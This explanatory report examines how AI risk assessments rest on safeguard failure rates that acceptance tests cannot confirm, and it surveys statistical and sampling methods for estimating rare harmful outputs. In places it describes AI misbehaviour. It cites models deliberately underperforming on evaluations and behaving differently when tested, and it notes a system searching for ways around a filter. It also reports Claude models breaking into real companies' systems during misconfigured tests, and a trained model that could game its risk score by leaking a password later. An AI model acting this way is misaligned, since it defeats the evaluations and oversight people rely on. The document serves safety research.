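# Checking the reliability figures in AI risk assessments that acceptance tests cannot confirm

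## Which reliability figures does an AI risk assessment depend on?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely and how severe the harms from a technology are. An analyst traces the sequences of events that could end in harm, gives each step a probability or a frequency, and multiplies these figures together. The method came to prominence during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries also adopted it (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*). In a nuclear plant, the sequences that matter most end in damage to the reactor core, and engineers use the results to decide where another layer of protection would help most.

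Several research groups have recently tried to apply the method to AI. Their assessments need the same kinds of input as a reactor assessment: how often something dangerous happens, how often each protection fails, and how bad the result is. Some of these figures come from tests, but others are judgements that no test a developer could run before release would confirm.

### Demands, failures and trees

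In PRA, a component is any part of a system that has its own figure in the assessment, so a model, a filter, a human reviewer and a written procedure all count. A safeguard is a component meant to stop a harmful sequence.

Analysts draw the sequences as trees. An event tree starts from the event that sets off the sequence and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and traces back what must have gone wrong to produce it. If several things must all go wrong, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 6% of dangerous answers and an overflowing queue sends out 4% of answers unread. If the two faults are independent, the chance that at least one lets a given dangerous answer through is 1 − (0.94 × 0.96), or just under 10%. A fault tree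 like this can supply the figure for a single branch point in an event tree.

A demand is an occasion when a component has to work, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails on one such occasion. This measure suits a component that is idle most of the time, like a fire alarm or a filter for dangerous outputs. A failure rate counts failures per unit of time or use. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) expresses this limit as one in 114,155 aircraft-years. To convert a probability of failure on demand into a failure rate, an analyst has to know how often demands occur. A filter that misses 0.1% of dangerous answers lets through one a year if 1,000 reach it annually, and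 100 a year if 100,000 do.

An acceptance test is a test run before release to decide whether a system may go into use. A developer might show a filter 2,000 dangerous answers and agree to release it only if it misses no more than two. The result covers those 2,000 answers on that day, but the risk assessment depends on a figure for a year or more of real use. Assumed reliability is the failure figure used in the assessment, and delivered reliability is the figure the component achieves in service. The two can differ by a lot without anyone noticing.

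### A worked example

A hypothetical AI service receives 100,000 dangerous requests a year. The model should refuse each one. If it complies, an output filter should block the answer, and if the filter misses it, a human reviewer should catch it. A few of the answers that get past all three safeguards lead to serious harm.

| Step | Demands or cases a year | Assumed figure | Carried to the next step, per year |
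|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies with the request | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Output filter misses the answer | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Human reviewer passes it | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| The answer leads to serious harm | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0001 |

The result is 0.0001 serious harms a year, or an average of one every 10,000 years. The event tree also accounts for the requests and answers stopped at each stage. The model refuses 99,000 requests, the filter blocks 999 answers, and the reviewer stops nine in ten of the few that remain.

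Because the result is a product, making any one figure ten times worse makes the result ten times worse. The result becomes 0.001 harms a year if just one of these things is true: the service gets a million requests instead of 100,000, the model complies with 10% of them, the filter misses 1%, the reviewer stops nothing, or a released answer has a 1% chance of doing serious harm. The effect is the same whether the wrong figure was carefully measured or guessed. If all four percentages are ten times worse, the service causes one serious harm a year. With ten times the requests as well, it causes ten.

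Some figures could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The reviewer already fails on one case in ten, so the true failure rate can be at most ten times higher. But if the filter turned out to do nothing, the total rate of serious harm would rise a thousandfold, to one every ten years. The lower a safeguard's claimed failure rate, the more the assessment can underestimate the risk if that rate is wrong, and very low failure rates are also hard to test.

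Multiplying these percentages also requires each one to apply to what the previous step lets through. The filter's 0.1% must be its miss rate on answers from a model that has just failed to recognise a dangerous request, and those answers may be harder to catch than obviously dangerous text.

### Judgement in bands

AI developers have no settled practice for choosing such figures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose systems, and that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. Two methods published in 2025 derive a figure in quite different ways.

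Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, built their risk assessment method around a workbook. An assessor goes through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, imagines how each item could lead to harm, and writes out the causal steps. In a simple case, the assessor multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The assessor then assigns the scenario a likelihood band and a severity level, which ranges from at least one death to 500 million or more.

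Each ordinary band spans a factor of ten. The top one, LL-8, runs from certainty down to 1 in 10, and the bottom one, LL-0, holds events that are impossible or nearly so. The published table has no band for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. The invented service has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious harm over one year, which is on the line between LL-4 and LL-5. A tenfold error in any one figure moves that chance by one band.

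Wisakanto and colleagues reasonably defend wide bands as a response to false precision, but wide bands do less about errors that compound across steps. If an assessor is too optimistic by a factor of ten at each of the four steps, the true rate is about one harm a year, and the scenario belongs in the top band.

The figures can come from system tests, monitoring of systems in use, theoretical argument, expert judgement, or red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its failures. In one of the paper's examples, a red team gets past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts. The assessor considers how well the exercise matches the pathway under study, then records the 30% as partial evidence for the step. Treating it as partial seems right, since real users will choose different attacks from the red team's.

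For every pathway, the assessor must also record the main assumptions and their justification, the quality of the evidence, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption changed. In a team, members estimate separately, compare their reasoning where their estimates differ, and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified after the comparison. These steps don't make a guess correct, but they let someone check later what it was based on.

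Wisakanto and colleagues describe validating estimates for rare or unprecedented events as a significant hurdle, and they do not expect different assessors to reproduce the results exactly. They also note that people have trouble telling one low probability from another. This affects the filter directly, because an expert who feels comfortable with 0.1% may feel just as comfortable with 0.01%.

### Why component arithmetic fits AI poorly

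The same paper gives reasons to doubt that combining component failure rates suits AI at all. An engineer can assess a power grid by drawing its generators, lines, transformers and breakers, working out how they connect, and combining their known failure rates. A modern neural network does not divide into such components, despite the efforts of researchers who study its internal mechanisms.

A second reason is that the network's decision-making is opaque and often changes. Developers change it through further training and new releases, and in advanced cases the system might change itself. A standard calculation of the average time between failures assumes that the system stays the same. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that analysts should instead think of a failure surface that varies over time, on which the system can find and exploit previously unknown ways to fail. They compare the task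 to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They add that testing gives only limited insight into risks a system has not yet displayed, and that harms can grow as they spread through connected systems.

The point about internal parts does less harm to the worked example than it first appears to, because the example treats the model as one component and counts its failures from outside, as an analyst might do with a human operator. The point about change is more serious, because it means the 1% applies only to one version of the model and one period's users. And if a system can look for ways around a filter, its failures will not be random like those of a worn relay, and may be concentrated where the filter is weakest.

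### Experts and simulation

Murray and colleagues, mostly at the organisation SaferAI, criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for what a model can do without measuring the resulting risk. They define risk as the product of three terms: how often something starts a harmful sequence, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm follows.

The work has six steps. First, analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Second, they break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage. Third, they estimate each parameter for a world where attackers get no real help from AI. Fourth, they pick measurable indicators of what an AI system can do, currently scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Fifth, experts estimate how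 each parameter would change if attackers had a system with a given score. Finally, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each parameter from the range an expert gave, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of values.

The fifth step supplies most of the AI-specific content. For each parameter, the experts consider about five levels of capability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task that an imagined system can reliably solve. At each level they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss the results as a group and estimate again. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

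Murray and colleagues tested whether one of their own expert reviewers would catch bad numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario without AI, rewrote the reasons to match, and told the reviewer only that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. For one stage of the attack, they had changed the estimate from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. This is encouraging, but the test involved a single expert who had been warned, and probabilities between 25% and 90%. It gives little reason to think that a reviewer would notice a filter figure of 0.1% that should have been 1%.

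The simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through to the final answer but adds no evidence about the world. Murray and colleagues also leave out some links between parameters. For example, more attackers would presumably try an attack that succeeds more often. They point out a larger problem, which is that all their estimates assume the benchmark scores are accurate. If testers fail to draw out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every scenario will understate the risk.

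### A demand figure taken apart

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks. It presents nine scenarios and shows the working for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm in enough detail to trace a figure back to its origin.

The analysts had to estimate the number of attackers in the scenario, where an attacker is a criminal group of about ten people. They started with roughly 700 affiliates of ransomware suppliers, a figure estimated from reports about a few well-known gangs. They assumed that about 200 were groups of the right kind and that 40% of those, or 80, attacked firms of this size. They then counted only groups that both steal data and lock the victim's systems. Published figures on data theft in ransomware attacks ranged from 30% to 96%; the analysts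 used 40%, which left 32 groups. About 29% of attacks begin with a software vulnerability, which reduced the number to ten. For attempts per group, an estimate based on working capacity gave 150 a year and one based on past attacks gave 350. The analysts chose 200.

Ten groups making 200 attempts each come to 2,000 attempts a year. The analysts' ranges are 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts per group, so the total could be as low as 75 or as high as 20,000. Like the 100,000 dangerous requests in the invented service, this total is the first figure in the calculation, and a reader might take it for the most certain. The data are sparse because attackers publish little about their operations, and mostly about successful attacks, while victims often keep quiet.

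Expert opinion on the effect of AI was scarce too. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the companion study and nine agreed, enough to cover only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five invented experts. On the scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

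The cyber study is one of the most detailed quantitative models of AI risk, but it contains no figure for the reliability of an AI safeguard. It makes the cautious and probably sensible assumption that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues say that one could include the probability that an attacker gets past the system's protections as a multiplying factor. They left it out because even the leading models of the time remained open to jailbreaking (prompting that defeats a model's refusals).

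### How a figure escapes the acceptance test

An acceptance test can reveal a lot about the invented service. If the developer sends the model 5,000 dangerous requests and the 1% compliance rate is right, the model should comply with about 50. If the true rate were 10%, it would comply with about 500, and the test would clearly show the error. A drill with 100 planted answers would show whether the reviewer lets through about ten. But these results describe particular inputs at a particular time, and there are four ways a test can fail to confirm a figure.

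A failure may be too rare for an acceptance test to observe. By the assessment's figures, a dangerous answer gets past all three safeguards once in ten years, and one in a thousand of those answers leads to serious harm. Nobody can stage the step from answer to harm in a test. The filter's misses are easier to test because a tester can write as many dangerous answers as time allows, but a test of a few hundred would probably show no misses and so could not establish the 0.1% miss rate.

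The figure may depend on how the system is used. The 100,000 requests come from the public, so no test before release produces them. The model's 1% compliance rate also depends on the public, because it is an average over the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in service. Suppose the model complies with 0.5% of crude requests and 10.5% of skilled ones. If one request in twenty is skilled, the average is 1%. If one in five is skilled, the average rises to 2.5%, even though the model has not changed.

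A reliability figure may also depend on other components. The filter's 0.1% applies only to answers from a model that has already failed, and the reviewer's 10% only to answers that the filter has already missed. A disguise that fools the model may fool the filter too, in which case testing each separately reveals little about how often both fail. At the assumed rates, one truly dangerous answer reaches the human reviewer each year, and it is a difficult one. Catching it is a different job from reviewing answers during a known drill.

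Lastly, the figure may change after the test as the developer retrains the model, users share ways around its safeguards, the review queue grows and experienced reviewers leave. Murray and colleagues found similar changes in cybercrime, where attackers, defenders and police keep adapting to one another, and they expect to need to revise and replace their models constantly.

Acceptance tests cannot confirm most of the figures in the example, each for more than one reason. The filter's figure has at least three: its misses are rare, they depend on what the model lets through, and attackers can learn to produce more of them. The table goes from 100,000 requests at the top to 0.0001 harms at the bottom, a reduction by a factor of a billion. The model and the reviewer, whose failures are common enough to show up in a modest test, account for a factor of a thousand. The remaining factor of a million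 comes from the filter and from the assumption that most answers that get out are harmless.

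## How small a failure rate can testing confirm?

The output filter in the worked example is assumed to miss only one dangerous answer in 1,000. A worse filter could still get through a test with no misses by luck, especially if the test is short. So even this best possible result can't rule out a higher miss rate, but a simple calculation gives an upper limit on how high it could plausibly be.

### The zero-failure rule

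Suppose the filter misses each test answer with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The tester finds the value of p that makes this chance 5% and rules out anything higher. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is roughly 3/n. About 3,000 tests without a miss therefore show, with 95% confidence, that p is below 1 in 1,000.

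The value 3/n is a 95% confidence bound. The 95% describes how strict the test is, since a filter whose failure rate is 3/n or higher would pass at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular filter is good enough also depends on what the developer knew about it beforehand.

| Failure figure to confirm | Failure-free testing needed, 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed, 99% confidence |
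|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 tests | 459 tests |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 tests | 4,603 tests |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 tests | 46,050 tests |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 tests | 4,605,168 tests |
| One per billion hours | 3.0 billion hours (about 342,000 years on one unit) | 4.6 billion hours (about 526,000 years on one unit) |

Confirming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

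The rule requires independent tests that represent real use, with the same chance of failure each time. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from the safety standard IEC 61508 with nearly the same numbers as the rule. They argue that most software does not have the same chance of failure each time. A program that keeps a count in 16 bits can work 65,535 times in a row and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, gives the usual defence of the statistics, which is that a fault causes a failure every time the right circumstances arise, but the software still has a failure rate because those circumstances arise with some probability.

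Both points seem right. The statistics work if the tests sample the circumstances properly, which is hard when a program's behavior depends on a counter or the date. This is less of a problem for a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh than for a program that runs for months, but it also affects an AI agent that keeps notes between tasks.

### When a test does fail

If the filter misses one answer, 2,995 tests are no longer enough to confirm a figure of 1 in 1,000. The tester now needs the chance of at most one failure, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1), to be 5%, which takes about 4,740 tests. Allowing two failures takes about 6,300. A tester who stops at 2,995 with one miss can claim only that the rate is below 1.6 in 1,000.

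The acceptance test described earlier used 2,000 dangerous answers and allowed two misses. A filter that passes with two misses could have a miss rate of up to 0.31%, three times the assumed 0.1%. Even with no misses, the upper bound would be 0.15%, so this test could never have confirmed the assumed rate.

Testers must decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 tests, sees one miss, and carries on to 4,740 in the hope of seeing no more. This gives the filter a second chance to pass, and a filter that really misses 1 in 1,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

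If the developer repairs the fault, the count of failure-free hours goes back to zero. As Daniels and Tudor point out, 10,000 hours without a failure is much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten repairs, although in both cases the program ends with no known faults. They would restart the count after any change to the software, unless someone can justify keeping the old data. For an AI developer, that would include every round of further training.

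A zero-failure test is also hard for a good system to pass. A filter that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 fails the 2,995-answer test 95% of the time. A filter needs a true miss rate of about 1 in 58,000 to have a 95% chance of passing. Developers who want to confirm a figure therefore need either a system much better than the figure or a longer test that allows some failures.

### A billion hours

Rushby traces aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours to the life of a fleet. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years log about ten million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and the fleet should never suffer any of them, each one can happen at most about once in a billion hours.

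Two papers from 1993 argued that nobody could confirm such a figure for software by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

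Even this would be a poor test. If the tester stops at the first failure and keeps the chance of rejecting a good system to 5%, a system that fails ten times too often will still pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures reduces the chance of passing such a system to a few percent, but raises the expected test time with 10,000 copies to 342 years.

Engineers often protect against hardware faults by running several units in parallel, and some hoped that running separately written versions of a program would protect against software faults in the same way. Butler and Finelli replied that the versions may fail together, and that someone would have to measure the rate of joint failures. If that rate has to be below one in a billion hours, measuring it runs into the original testing problem.

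Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. They saw the fundamental problem as a shortage of evidence, which better statistics could not solve. A manufacturer might well build an ultra-dependable system, but nobody would know it was that dependable until it had been in use for a very long time.

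### Finding and fixing faults

Developers do not normally run a finished program and wait. They test it, repair whatever fails, and test it again, and the times between failures usually get longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these times to estimate how reliable the program is now and how reliable it will become. Littlewood and Strigini considered these models accurate enough for modest targets, provided the tests resemble real use. They applied one to failures recorded during testing of a command and control system. These are four of the ten points they published:

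| Failures found so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Testing time divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.5 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini, who saw this pattern repeatedly, explained that a program starts with many faults, some of which cause failures much more often than others. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the developers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

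Repairs can also add faults. Most growth models assume that every repair works, or average out the ones that don't. Littlewood and Strigini considered this unsafe for critical software, since a bad repair could make the program worse by any amount. The only way to be sure of a repair seemed to be another long run of the program without failures.

Butler and Finelli applied growth models to the billion-hour target, using published data from six small debugging experiments. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the data fairly well, with each repair cutting the failure rate by a factor of about four. Extending the line suggested that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years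 to find it. Across the six programs, finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the line stays straight.

### Good practice and proof

If testing cannot confirm the figure, a developer might point to the care that went into the system. Safety standards rely on the same idea when they require more checks for more dangerous software. Rushby describes the aviation guideline DO-178B, which sets 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 where it would be "hazardous" and 66 where it would be "catastrophic". The target failure rates are roughly one in 100,000 hours, one in 10 million hours and one in a billion hours, respectively. Rushby asks how eight more objectives could make software a hundred times more reliable, and how one more could add another factor of a hundred. The objectives are mostly about whether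 the software meets its specification, and nobody has shown how meeting them translates into a failure rate.

A good record with earlier products is limited evidence that a new one will meet its target. If a development method has produced n systems and all of them succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), given no other information. After ten successes, the new system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target, even assuming that the new project is similar to the old ones. Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

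The smallest failure rate that testing can confirm depends on the system, the available evidence and the money someone is willing to spend. Rushby considered testing feasible down to about 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and Littlewood and Strigini quoted draft British nuclear guidance that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software was more reliable than that. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after 20 years, they objected to readers who had taken such a number as their conclusion.

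### Running an AI model many times

Butler and Finelli found an exception to their own argument. If a system gets few inputs in service and a tester can run each one quickly, testing can cover centuries of use. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that receives ten a second in service would need over a million years of testing to confirm that it meets their target, while one that receives a single input a month would need 16 days. They set this exception aside because it doesn't apply to real-time control systems, but it does apply to many AI safeguards. The filter in the example faces 1,000 dangerous answers a year. If each answer takes a tenth of a second to check, the 2,995-answer test covers about three years of use in five minutes.

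Cost is also a much smaller obstacle. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) needed about 1,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to generate and grade one response. At that rate, the three million tests needed to confirm a failure rate of 1 in a million would use about 5.4 billion tokens, which would cost $5,400 at an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens. Long tasks for AI agents would cost much more, but a large developer could afford to confirm failure rates well below 1 in 10,000.

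Finding three million tests that are really separate is harder. Broadwater put about 90 prompts on safety and security topics to four models. A conventional check used three responses per prompt. A deeper check used 100, with the model's randomness setting at zero, and found failures on prompts that had looked safe. Google's Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%. When Broadwater also counted other failures to refuse, the rates rose to 19.5% and 1.7%, so the gap between the two models depended heavily on what counted as a failure.

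Each model gave 9,000 responses, but it would be wrong to put n = 9,000 into the zero-failure rule. Broadwater treats the responses as independent and warns that this may make the results look more certain than they are. The repeats also show only how the model handles those 90 prompts. If all 9,000 responses had been safe, the rule with n = 9,000 would give a bound of 0.03%. But with only 90 prompts, as many as 3.3% of similar prompts could still make the model fail every time.

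In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Another model judged whether each answer was harmful, and at this scale small errors in judging matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests. Olmo's low result suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made huge simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the means of judging each result could be trusted.

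Using mass sampling in place of the missing years of testing therefore requires assuming that the inputs are independent draws from real use and that the grader makes mistakes much less often than the system fails.

### Sampling where failures are likely

A tester can save effort by making failures more common and then correcting for it, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and an altered version gives it once in ten. The altered version gives the answer 10,000 times as often, so the tester counts each occurrence as 1/10,000 of a failure. If 100 of 1,000 samples from the altered version contain the answer, they add up to 0.01 failures, and dividing by 1,000 gives the original rate of 1 in 100,000. In general, the estimate is the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the samples, where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise,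 p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, and q(x) is the altered model's.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling to search for inputs likely to make a model produce one particular token. They compared it with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and importance sampling performed best, according to the forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Risk assessments need figures this small, but the event being estimated is still a model picking one given token on a precisely defined set of inputs, whereas a harmful answer can take countless forms.

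Angell and colleagues studied whole answers. They made each model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, then mixed the altered model with the original to keep the two from differing too much. They drew 1,000 answers per request from the mixture and compared the corrected estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The results mostly agreed, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

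The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the estimates for those requests were not checked against a direct count. Some of the published estimates are extremely small, including one of 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When another AI model reworded the question, without trying to trick Phi-4, the highest estimate among 25 versions was 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher. Even if the first figure is right, it is almost no guide to how often the model will fail when people ask in their own words.

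The method also requires access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering. Its main assumption is that the altered model produces every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample. The correction gives the right average in theory as long as the altered model could produce each harmful answer, but if one kind of failure remains rare in both models, 1,000 samples will probably contain no examples of it. The estimate will then be too low, and evaluators will not be able to tell from the data.

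### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Making a model fail on purpose can be dangerous if the failures are serious. Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures from queries that had not yet caused any (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). They gave each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get refusals in a test, but one might produce the behaviour once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

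The method uses the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest stands for roughly the worst query in 1,000, the second for the worst in 500, and so on. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores will often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in 100,000.

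To test this, they had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most of the experiments, a query's elicitation probability was the chance that it would produce one specific sentence containing dangerous instructions. This is quick to calculate but misses the same instructions in other words.

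The forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for fitting a standard bell curve to all the scores. The share of forecasts within a factor of ten was 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. A smaller experiment, which sampled full answers and looked for a key word, had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

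Forecasts that are too low matter most in a safety assessment, and 34% of the forecasts of the worst query were too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Someone who used the forecast as an upper limit would still be wrong about one time in three, compared with at most one in 20 for a 95% confidence bound. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, and always drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. They expected the method to extend to billions of queries but could not check this.

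Angell and colleagues later combined this kind of forecast with their own estimates of harmful answers. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst results among the other 70%, and the forecasts matched well. But this was an easy test, because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first and, since the split was random, probably consisted mostly of new wordings of requests already in the first.

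*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes three sources of error in the forecasts. The first is chance, which tends to make forecasts too high when ten points are plotted in the usual way. The second is that the line can bend beyond the tested range, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is that real use can include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about 100.

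The forecast therefore assumes that the line stays straight and that the test already contains the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60, though it covered only 2,050 further prompts.

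Instead of changing the forecast, Schwarzer and Niekum trained models so that the riskiest results in a large set of inputs fell closer to the line drawn through the results from a small set. In an artificial game where users try to extract a password, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But the training needs risk scores for a set of inputs as large as the one being forecast, so someone has to run the big test at least once. The training can also teach a model to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. The researchers looked for such late leaks in thousands of longer replies from the trained models and found none.

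## How well do measurements before release predict failure rates in use?

A bigger test reduces random error, but not the error caused by differences between the test and real use. If a filter misses 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous answers that testers get from a model and 1 in 50 of those that real users get, even a million tests will give a miss rate of about 1 in 1,000, a twentieth of the rate in use. Few developers have published evidence on how large such differences are. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which forecast how often its models would misbehave and then measured how often they did after release.

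### Why a bigger test may not help

The inputs used in testing often differ from those a system receives in use. Developers usually measure a neural network's accuracy on examples held back from its training data, and these resemble the rest of that data much more than real inputs do. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to rely on hospital watermarks in the X-rays. Testing it on held-back X-rays from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem.

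To address this, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use an event tree that first separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The overall failure rate then depends on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, just as the model's compliance rate in the worked example depends on the share of requests that are skilled. They estimate this share while the system runs, using an automatic detector and allowing for its mistakes. On five image datasets, their accuracy estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. This was better than the conventional test, but even a one-point error is ten times the filter's assumed miss rate of 0.1%.

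Testers can also be wrong about the test environment. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

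Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A tester can reduce all three problems by making the test as much like real use as possible.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with conversations that users have already had. The method has five steps:

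1. Pick user messages at random from the recent traffic of an existing model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a list of categories and a grader for each, then count how often the grader flags a reply. This rate is the forecast.
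5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

In the worked example, no test before release could produce the 100,000 dangerous requests. The first step deals with this by using the previous model's traffic, which contains real requests in roughly the proportions seen in use, including the mix of crude and skilled ones.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, eleven for forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine for behaviour such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. For the earlier models, the researchers worked out retrospectively what the method would have forecast.

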